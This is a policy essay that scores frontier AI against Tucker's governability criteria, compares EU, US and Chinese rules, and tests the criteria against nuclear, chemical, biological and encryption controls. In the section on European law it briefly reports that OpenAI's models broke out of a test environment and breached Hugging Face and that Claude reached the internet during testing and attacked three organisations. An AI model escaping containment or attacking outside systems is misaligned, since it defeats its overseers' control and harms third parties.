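Methods have exactly the same scores as DNA shuffling, one of Tucker's cases, so they should rate low on governability. Released weights match drugs that act on the mind. Tucker placed only DNA shuffling and these drugs in the worst corner of his chart, where the risk of misuse is high and governability is low.

The training run is harder to rate. It averages 2.4, as do two of Tucker's technologies, one of which he labelled high and the other medium. His alternative test is whether a technology does well on most of the criteria. The run scores high on three of the five, so a high rating is reasonable, but changing one score could overturn it. An assessor who counted data and skill as part of the run could lower embodiment to medium. The average would then fall to 2.2, which is medium by either cut-off, and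 the run would no longer qualify for hard law. An assessor who instead treated chips as the one element on which everything depends would raise convergence, bringing the average to 2.6, which is high by either cut-off.

No single change can make a hosted model rate high, but three together can, and all three are defensible for a new model that only vetted partners can use. Embodiment could be rated high because the provider can cut off access quickly, maturity because the model is not yet on general sale, and diffusion because few countries supply such models. The average would then be 2.4, the same as for the training run. For released weights, an assessor might raise embodiment to medium because the weights need chips to run. The average would then be 1.6, which qualifies for soft law if the average is rounded, but not if the scale is divided into equal thirds.

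### Two other ways to combine the scores

Someone who thinks a control fails at its weakest point would use the lowest score instead of the average. All four units would then rate low, because they all score low on rate of advance. The same method would rate eleven of Tucker's fifteen technologies low, four medium and none high, so it would exclude binding rules even for the chemical micro process devices. This is too strict for choosing measures, but the lowest score does help to predict how a measure will fail. Rules on training runs will go out of date, and rules on released weights will fail sooner because people can copy the file.

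The opposite approach is to look for the strongest point of control, meaning a step that nobody can skip and that an identifiable organisation can police. Tucker does this for synthetic DNA. The assessor has to identify the actual step rather than take the highest score, which would make published methods highly governable because they belong to one profession. The point of control is the data centre for a training run, the provider's computers for a hosted model, and, until publication, the developer for released weights. Before publication, the weights are as easy to control as the training run that produced them, because the same company holds them on the same premises.

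This approach is the most useful for deciding where to put a rule, but it encourages too much optimism. A government may have strong control over one developer and none over another that publishes an equally good model from abroad. The average at least lowers the score when a technology has spread to many countries.

### The measures that follow

By Tucker's steps, a government could consider the full range of measures for training runs, from hard law to norms. For hosted models it would consider soft law and normative measures, and for released weights and methods it would rely mainly on norms. An AI version of his menu, arranged by whom or what each measure acts on, might look like this:

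| Target | Hard law | Soft law | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Export licences for chips; a treaty limiting training runs | Joint testing by national AI institutes | Pledges not to turn models on hospitals or power grids |
| Institution | Mandatory testing and incident reports; inspection of data centres | Codes of practice; company safety frameworks | Pressure from customers and investors |
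| Individual | Security vetting of staff who can reach the weights; criminal penalties for hacking | Voluntary identity checks on users | Whistleblowing channels; training for engineers |
| Product | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Staged release; shared testing standards | Publishing a model's known dangers |
| Knowledge | Export licences for unpublished weights | Review before publishing weights or methods | Researchers' customs about what to publish |

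Some of the measures depend on others. A voluntary testing standard is more effective if customers refuse untested models, and mandatory incident reporting is more effective if staff can safely report what their employer leaves out.

### Costing one measure

Tucker's last step is to weigh costs and benefits. For example, a binding rule could require developers to wait 30 days before publishing the weights of a very capable model and to let outsiders test it in the meantime. Such a rule is hard law, and the low governability rating of released weights would count against using it.

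Thirty days is long enough for a standard set of outside tests, which takes METR one to two weeks. The main drawback is that legitimate users get each model a month later. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a month, so the delay would leave users with somewhat weaker models.

The rule is worth having if

p × s × H > D + T

where p is the chance that testing finds a danger serious enough to stop or change the release, s is the share of the harm that this prevents, H is the harm an unchanged release would cause, D is the cost of the delay and T is the cost of the tests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the delay costs users $20 million, the tests cost $2 million, and one model in twenty fails. If stopping a release prevents half of the harm, the rule pays for itself when a dangerous release would do more than $880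 million of damage (22 ÷ 0.025). If stopping it prevents only a tenth, because similar models are available elsewhere, the figure rises to $4.4 billion. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, so neither figure is absurd, but very few attacks have been that costly.

The result depends heavily on s, which depends on who has to obey the rule. A rule for American developers alone would prevent very little, because their best open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. NTIA's *Recommendations*, the policy chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, argues more generally that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights depends largely on other countries agreeing to them. A rule that covers every developer selling into a large market has a better chance of passing the test.

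The last consideration is whether the main interested parties would accept the measure. They are more likely to accept a temporary wait than a ban. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), a group that included AI company staff and advocates of open models, agreed that "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages, was prudent for some models. They also found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should have kept back, but they wrote this long before open-weight models could turn security fixes into working attacks.

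### European law

Tucker advises assessors to look at existing rules before proposing new ones, and to check whether the responsible agency can enforce them.

The EU's AI Act applies hard law to all general-purpose models, hosted or released. Their providers must document how they built and tested the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also requires providers of systemic-risk models to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for this testing particularly before the model first goes on the market.

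Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's guide, the Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

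The EU AI Office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

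The EU's first serious case concerns models that companies were still testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies.

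It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it applies to incidents during testing, but Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development.

### American and Chinese rules

The US federal government relies mostly on soft law for the models themselves. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing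 AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy weakens the framework even as soft law, because customers and journalists can't tell whether a company has met a standard they can't read.

The same order prioritizes prosecuting cybercrime, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Otherwise, federal hard law applies mainly to chips, through export licences, and occasionally to a single model, as when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

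California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, so the law applies before a model is on sale. It also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

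These state laws may not last. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes the president's attempt to curb them, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state statutes, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat that would do so for three years.

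China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice this includes the main chatbots. The measures focus more on content than on cyberattacks or weapons. They also exclude research and services not offered to the public in China, so they do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights for people abroad to download.

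### Company frameworks and restricted release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Anthropic's security levels come from these frameworks. In Tucker's terms, the frameworks are self-regulation, and a company can rewrite its own when it becomes inconvenient.

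Lawmakers have begun to build on these voluntary documents. SB 53 makes a company answerable to the state if it breaks the framework it wrote. In the EU, providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Tucker's steps treat hard and soft law as separate options that a technology qualifies for at different scores, but in these cases the law creates the obligation and leaves the detail to a voluntary document, which is easier to update.

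Companies have also restricted their most capable models to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.6. This is soft law applied to a hosted model, the approach recommended for a medium rating. It also temporarily keeps the model in the state where hard law would be easiest to apply.

### Where practice and prescription differ

| Unit | Measures the rating supports | Main measures in force, December 2026 | Comparison |
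|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | Full range | US chip licences; California's rules on internal use; disputed coverage in the EU | Less hard law than the rating allows |
| Hosted model | Soft law and norms | EU, Californian and Chinese hard law; voluntary US testing; company frameworks | Stricter, except at US federal level |
| Released weights | Norms | EU and Californian hard law; no US federal control | Stricter in the EU and California |
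| Methods for building models | Norms | Company secrecy and researchers' customs | Roughly as prescribed |

For training runs, current practice seems to be at fault. Few companies carry out frontier runs, their sites are hard to hide, and this summer's breaches came from inside two of those companies. It would be simple to direct a binding duty at them to contain models under test and tell the authorities promptly when containment fails. Europe instead has to argue about whether a law written mainly for products covers work in the laboratory. The rating is only just "high", but a reporting duty costs little enough to pass most cost-benefit tests.

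For hosted models, the criteria look more at fault. One reason the rating is only medium is that models improve quickly, but this is a much bigger problem for a rule that names particular abilities or numbers than for a power to make a named company withdraw its product. The EU's testing duty also refers to the "state of the art", so regulators can expect better tests each year without amending the law. There is therefore good evidence that governments can apply hard law to hosted models, but much less evidence that the law has reduced misuse, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

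### Should released weights be left to norms?

Tucker's advice to rely mainly on norms here is uncomfortable, since it gives some of the most dangerous technologies the weakest controls.

The advice makes sense for a file that is already public. Even the EU's power to recall a model achieves little at that point. Removing the file from the developer's download page and from a sharing site would put off casual users, but everyone who already has the file keeps it. A ban on possession would mostly burden law-abiding researchers and businesses, since extortionists are already breaking the law.

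Norms have had a small effect, as Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 shows. They influence developers who care about their reputations, but not someone who has downloaded an altered copy of a model to commit a crime.

Tucker's own cases also count against taking the advice literally. Drugs that act on the mind have the same five scores as released weights, yet governments license their manufacture, require prescriptions and imprison dealers. The low score reflects the knowledge needed to discover such drugs, but governments regulate the physical product. Tucker also gave synthetic biology with standard parts a low score, but suggested that its registry of parts could restrict access and that everyone given access could undergo security vetting. He was evidently willing to consider stricter measures for a low-scoring technology if there was a point where someone could apply them.

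The opportunity to restrict weights comes before publication, and NTIA concluded that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them before they reach the market, even if the developers intend to give the weights away. Tucker suggested a rule that would make laboratories report risky technologies before disclosing them. Scoring weights only after release overlooks this opportunity.

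Governance is still possible after a model's release, though not through the weights file itself. NTIA expected that the most effective way to reduce risk would often be downstream of the weights, such as by restricting the physical materials that a dangerous design requires. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would be hard law of this kind, and it would work equally well against someone using a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

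Tucker's fifth step would be better if it required the assessor to look for an earlier or later point with a higher score, put any binding rule there, and use norms for whatever the rule can't cover. The cost-benefit step would then have to limit what gets regulated, because every technology has something upstream of it, and a critic could fairly object that the change would otherwise justify regulating almost anything. A month's wait before publishing the weights of a few very capable models might pass the cost-benefit step. Licensing research papers because they describe methods that could one day produce such models almost certainly would not, since it would delay thousands of harmless papers to catch a handful, and researchers abroad could publish the same ideas anyway.

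## Checking the criteria against past control regimes

Tucker wrote the criteria for technologies that governments had barely started to control, so his case studies could not show whether high or low ratings predict anything. An assessor can roughly test the criteria against older controls by scoring a technology as it stood when the controls began, working out which measures Tucker's steps would have supported, and comparing those measures with what governments did and what happened next.

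### Scores at the start of controls

The table covers five technologies. Encryption appears twice because it moved from machines to software while governments were already controlling it. As before, 3 means high governability and 1 means low.

| Technology | Embodiment | Maturity | Convergence | Rate of advance | International diffusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment, 1968 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
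| Toxic chemicals and precursors, 1985–1993 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Pathogens, 1972 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Encryption machines, about 1950 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Encryption software, 1992 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Intrusion software, 2013 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, five countries had large enrichment plants. Most of these plants used gaseous diffusion, which needs enormous buildings and as much electricity as a city. The rate of advance scores medium because gas centrifuges, which need less space and far less power, were close to commercial use.

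Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are physical goods, and chemists and chemical engineers can produce them without much help from other fields. The main nerve agents were decades old when exporting countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 and when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. These chemicals score low on the diffusion criterion because any country with a chemical industry could make some of them.

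Pathogens rate medium on embodiment because a culture is physical but easy to multiply. Hospitals and laboratories worldwide kept pathogens in 1972, the year of the Biological Weapons Convention. Encryption software and intrusion software (programs that get past a computer's defences) are both code. Each comes mainly from one field, changes quickly and is available almost everywhere.

Enrichment rates high whether the assessor rounds the average or divides the scale into equal thirds, so every kind of measure was worth considering. Chemicals rate medium by rounding and high by thirds. Pathogens rate medium either way, which supports soft law and norms. Tucker labelled DNA shuffling low, and encryption software and intrusion software have the same five scores, so following his steps would have meant relying mainly on norms for both.

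### Uranium enrichment

The NPT let five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He was pressing for a nuclear test ban, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. By the end of 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear explosive, and Israel probably had weapons too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states, which together had about 12,187 weapons in January 2026.

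Of the four nuclear-armed states beyond the original five, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 article from the American think tank CSIS, notes that no other country has withdrawn and that none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

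The technology has spread further than the weapons. Harris counts 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium by 2016. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment therefore always depended slightly less on hardware than its score suggests. But the buyers still needed specialised parts, which customs officers and intelligence agencies could look for.

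The treaty's effect on proliferation is hard to establish. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Small samples and secret weapons programmes make such studies less reliable. More fundamentally, countries choose whether to join. A government with no interest in the bomb loses little by joining, so members would have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

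Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that otherwise looked similar. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members, almost a sixfold difference. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that a hidden influence would have to be very large to reverse it. But governments that want a bomb try to hide it, and matching can't correct for what nobody can observe, so the study is good evidence that the treaty had an effect but much weaker evidence that the effect was sixfold.

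The treaty is now under severe strain in Iran. An opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, which ended continuous monitoring, according to SIPRI.

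In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Tehran as facing a decision about whether to stay in the treaty. *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) reports that on 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving. It also reports that IAEA members voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, and that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Such rewards are a poor substitute for inspectors. Enrichment itself is no harder to govern than it was in 2015, so Tucker's criteria can't explain why control has deteriorated so badly.

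### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest verification of any treaty banning a whole class of weapons. This is a poor fit with the criteria, which imply that chemistry should have been difficult to control because the industry was mature and worldwide by 1993. The Convention binds every member equally, whereas the NPT exempts five. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit civilian plants as well as military sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' notice. The target cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of a 41-member council can stop the inspection.

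On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW (2023) puts the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, and Russia and the United States held more than 90% of the total.

The chemicals' scores on the other three criteria explain part of this success. Because the main agents change slowly, a list of dangerous chemicals stays useful for years. The goods are also physical, and an army needs them by the tonne, so companies have to buy, ship and record large amounts of precursors. Inspectors can compare those records with what they find. None of the five criteria covers whether inspectors can count the controlled goods, though for chemicals this probably mattered more than how many countries had them.

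Industry support also helped the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical manufacturers took part in designing the inspections and supported ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. By contrast, Harris reports that the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

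The destruction figure covers only what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a programme, which inspectors were thought to have eliminated by 2016. SIPRI reports that OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Member states suspended Syria's rights under the convention in 2021, and Russia shielded it in the Security Council. Syria began to cooperate fully only after a new government took over, and in 2025 it promised to help dismantle what remained.

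More recent allegations involve Sudan and Ukraine. OPCW experts confirmed in 2025 that a riot-control agent was present at battlefield sites in Ukraine, and several states asked Russia to explain. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, its strongest tool. The use of challenge inspections has therefore depended on whether any government was willing to formally accuse another, rather than on inspectors' capabilities.

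### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, which is formally a stronger control than a medium rating supports, but in practice it works more like a norm. It has no inspectors, and its support unit has three full-time staff, according to Wasil and colleagues. Members are supposed to report every year on their high-risk laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports.

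The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, set up a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing. The programme employed over 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had no right to inspect, so they could not establish the cause. The programme's full scale emerged only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

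Members began studying possible inspections in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. The American ambassador argued that a cheat could still hide work in facilities it did not have to declare. Companies also worried about their trade secrets. The ambassador's argument had some merit, because a cheat could sterilise a fermenter and go back to making vaccine before inspectors arrived. The pathogens' medium rating reflects this difficulty fairly well.

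SIPRI counts 190 members of the Biological Weapons Convention and judges that the norm against biological weapons remains strong. At the end of 2025, talks on strengthening the treaty were deadlocked over procedure. No other violation on the scale of the Soviet program has come to light, but this is only modestly reassuring because the treaty has no inspections.

### Encryption and intrusion software

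During the Cold War, Western governments treated encryption equipment much like weapons and coordinated their export licences through a committee called CoCom, which the Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced. Encryption equipment then consisted mostly of machines that a few companies sold mainly to governments, but by the early 1990s encryption had become software. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for illegal export and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters printed the program's source code as a book, since the rules did not cover books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

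From 1992, American companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A computer testing a million keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 13 days, and one testing a billion a second can do it in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit only doubles the work, so faster computers kept weakening the protection that any fixed key length gave. In 1998, a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. By 1999, a survey at George Washington University had found encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers hardly needed American ones.

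In January 2000 the US government allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most buyers after a technical review. Encryption is still on the control lists, but ordinary products now need little more than paperwork. Officials could fairly argue that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, which was uncommon in everyday software for most of the 1990s, and so let intelligence agencies read more traffic. But the controls also weakened security long after they were relaxed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that attackers could make browsers use them.

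The intrusion software controls began with a much narrower target, the spyware that European companies had sold to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to require licences for exporting systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. But security researchers test networks and demonstrate flaws with much the same techniques that spyware companies use. Under a broad reading of the controls, a researcher who reported a flaw to a foreign software company might need an export licence. In 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

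The US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and went back to renegotiate the agreement. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members narrowed the text and exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Industry protests like those of 2015 later helped to end the 2025 rule on model weights.

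The controls have worked better against spyware companies than against intrusion software in general. Italy withdrew a broad export licence from the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, and German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher in 2023 with selling to Turkey without a licence. An assessor scoring commercial spyware in 2013 could have rated it high for maturity, since there were few sellers, and medium for diffusion, which would have raised the average from 1.6 to 2.0. But some of the best-known spyware comes from Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member.

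Updating the lists has since become harder. Every Wassenaar decision needs consensus, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has blocked updates since it invaded Ukraine, so other members have introduced some controls on their own.

### What explains the outcomes?

| Technology | Measures the rating supports | What governments adopted | Outcome |
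|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Full range | Treaty with inspections, export licences | Nine nuclear-armed states; monitoring lost in Iran |
| Toxic chemicals | Soft law, possibly the full range | Treaty with inspections, export licences | Declared stockpiles destroyed; later use in Syria |
| Pathogens | Soft law and norms | Treaty without inspections, export licences | A vast secret Soviet programme |
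| Encryption software | Mainly norms | Export licences | Mostly relaxed by 2000 |
| Intrusion software | Mainly norms | Export licences | Narrowed in 2017 |

The averages put the technologies in roughly the right order. Governments kept strong controls on the two with the highest scores, agreed a treaty without inspections for the one in the middle, and retreated from controls on the two with the lowest. Encryption supports the criteria particularly well because the policy stayed much the same while the average fell from 2.6 for machines to 1.6 for software, and licences that had been practical for machines became very hard to enforce.

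However, governability does not explain the timing well. Chemicals score higher than pathogens, yet their treaty came 21 years later. In 1968 British diplomats proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because they expected chemical weapons to be harder to ban. Several armies valued their chemical arsenals and would not give them up without proof that others had done the same. Biological weapons seemed less useful, and President Nixon had renounced them in 1969. The United States could therefore accept a treaty without inspections in 1972, when the Soviet Union opposed having inspectors on its territory. By 1993 the Cold War was over and both countries were willing to destroy their chemical stockpiles.

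Military value also helps explain why governments have done so little about hacking tools. In Harris's volume, Herbert Lin gives four reasons why few controls on cyber weapons exist. Two are close to Tucker's criteria: the technology is everywhere, and people can acquire the expertise by too many routes for anyone to block. The other two, which have nothing to do with governability, are that governments find the weapons too useful to give up and that most attacks do too little harm to create a strong taboo.

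The number of measures in use is also a poor guide to governability. Harris lists 27 kinds of measure and records which have been applied to each technology. Biology has 25, nuclear technology 22 (one of them partial) and information technology five, yet Harris ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of the three. The count may be a little unfair, because some measures, such as the review of scientific manuscripts, suit biology better than nuclear technology. It also gives a code of conduct the same weight as an inspection. One of the two measures biology lacks is international oversight of national activities, which would have mattered most against Biopreparat.

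Tucker's criteria assume a government that wants to control the technology. Two histories in Tucker's 2010 report show what can happen when the government itself misuses it. The first concerns the V-agents, nerve agents that Britain developed from an insecticide. Porton Down, the British chemical weapons laboratory, was short of money after the Second World War, so it asked chemical companies to report any very toxic compounds they found. It presented the request as defensive and promised to protect trade secrets. Many companies still resisted, and the effort produced only one useful lead.

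The other history concerns LSD, which the CIA tested on people without their knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s, hoping to use it for interrogation and mind control. In the early 1950s one Swiss company made nearly all the world's supply, so the drug would have scored well on maturity and diffusion, but this did not protect the people it was tested on. In his case study, Mark Wheelis blames extreme secrecy, a lack of oversight, fear of the Soviet Union and medical societies' reluctance to discipline their members. Several of the doctors had serious moral doubts but no safe way to report them.

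In the same report, Michael Tu compares the two histories and points out that states have misused new technologies more often than terrorists because states have more money and expertise. He suggests doing more to influence the people and institutions that turn civilian technology to hostile use, for example through independent review and whistleblower protection. The Soviet programme supports his argument, since two insiders revealed what had gone undetected under the treaty for 16 years.

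Most plausibly, governability limits which measures can work, while military value and politics decide whether governments want them to work. American officials badly wanted to restrict encryption but could not. The OPCW's members had the power to send inspectors anywhere at short notice but never used it. Verification is harder to treat as a separate explanation, because governments accept inspectors most readily when they have already decided to give up the weapon.

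### How far to trust the test

Anyone who scores these technologies now knows what happened later, and that knowledge can easily influence the scores. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and Tucker dates the basic method of genetic engineering to 1973. An assessor scoring pathogens on rate of advance in 1972 might have called microbiology slow and scored it high, while one who knew that genetic engineering was coming would score it low.

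A few defensible scoring changes remove the gap between chemistry and biology. If an assessor scores chemicals medium on embodiment, because the recipes were public, and medium on rate of advance, because the Soviet Union was secretly developing new nerve agents, their average falls to 2.0. If the same assessor scores pathogens high on rate of advance, their average rises to 2.0 as well. The criteria then no longer predict that the chemical weapons treaty would have inspections and the biological weapons treaty would not.

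There are also too few cases. If encryption is counted only as software, there are 30 ways to sort the five technologies into two strong regimes, one intermediate regime and two weak ones, so a random guess would match history about once in 30 attempts. A match would be moderately impressive if the scorer had not known the answers, but five cases still could not show which of the five criteria accounted for it. All five are also technologies that governments tried to control. A fairer sample would include some that governments considered controlling but left alone.

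Finally, nobody knows what would have happened without the controls. Kennedy's forecast is a poor guide to this, since many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one, and American security guarantees gave some of them a reason not to. Some of the 72,304 tonnes would have been destroyed without the treaty, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty did give other countries proof of the destruction.

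### Lessons for AI

Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements to find lessons for an international agreement on AI. Above all, they conclude that such an agreement will need robust verification, which might include inspections of data centres, access to code, and hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code. They contrast the IAEA and the OPCW, which have inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

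The contrast between regimes with and without inspectors is not sharp, because the IAEA missed Iran's secret work and the OPCW at first missed what Syria had kept of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors are most useful once someone has told them where to look. In Iran they could confirm an allegation within months, whereas suspicions about the Soviet biological programme, which no inspectorate could check, lasted for more than a decade. An AI agreement would therefore need both inspectors and protection for informants, particularly if only a few engineers at one company know about a forbidden training run.

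Wasil and colleagues also recommend rewarding members with shared benefits, employing strong technical staff and giving leading countries extra influence. The IAEA, for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might borrow from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces. An agreement between two countries avoids the deadlock of Wassenaar, but a dispute between them can end it. Russia suspended its participation in the last START treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

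Harris and her co-authors, James Acton and Lin, wrote about dual-use technology in general, not AI. Harris concludes that governments rarely restrict their own use of a technology unless they see a serious risk to human life. When governments disagree about the threat, they expect something in return for accepting limits, as the countries without nuclear weapons did. She also thinks controls will remain limited unless governments, companies and scientists all accept responsibility for them. If her first conclusion holds for AI, governments will probably agree to limit biological misuse well before they agree to limit hacking, even though the evidence that models help attackers is much stronger for hacking.

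Harris's hopes for the near future were less reliable. In 2016 she thought the new Iran deal might become a model for strengthening the whole nuclear regime, but the United States left it two years later, under a new president and without any change in centrifuge technology.

The frontier training run has the same scores today as uranium enrichment had in 1968, except that it scores low instead of medium on rate of advance because it is advancing faster. The resemblance favours an agreement with inspections among the few countries that carry out such runs, rather than a treaty that needs 193 members. But the difference in speed matters. Enrichment hardly changed during the formal negotiations on the NPT, which took about three years. If the computation used for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 125-fold in three years.

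## Where frontier AI breaks the assumptions of the criteria

A frontier training run and a 1968 enrichment plant score almost the same on Tucker's criteria, but the criteria leave out some important differences. In chemistry and biology, Tucker could assume five things: that harm requires someone who intends it, that experts can list the dangerous items, that governments want to restrain the technology, that the danger comes with possession, and that the technology is of little use to the people guarding against it. None of these assumptions was ever completely true, and each fails at least partly for frontier AI. Some of these failures make frontier AI easier to govern.

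### Harm without a malicious user

A drum of nerve-agent ingredients does nothing until someone uses it. Pathogens can escape, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk, but laboratories have separate safety rules for accidents, so Tucker could leave accidents out of his misuse rating.

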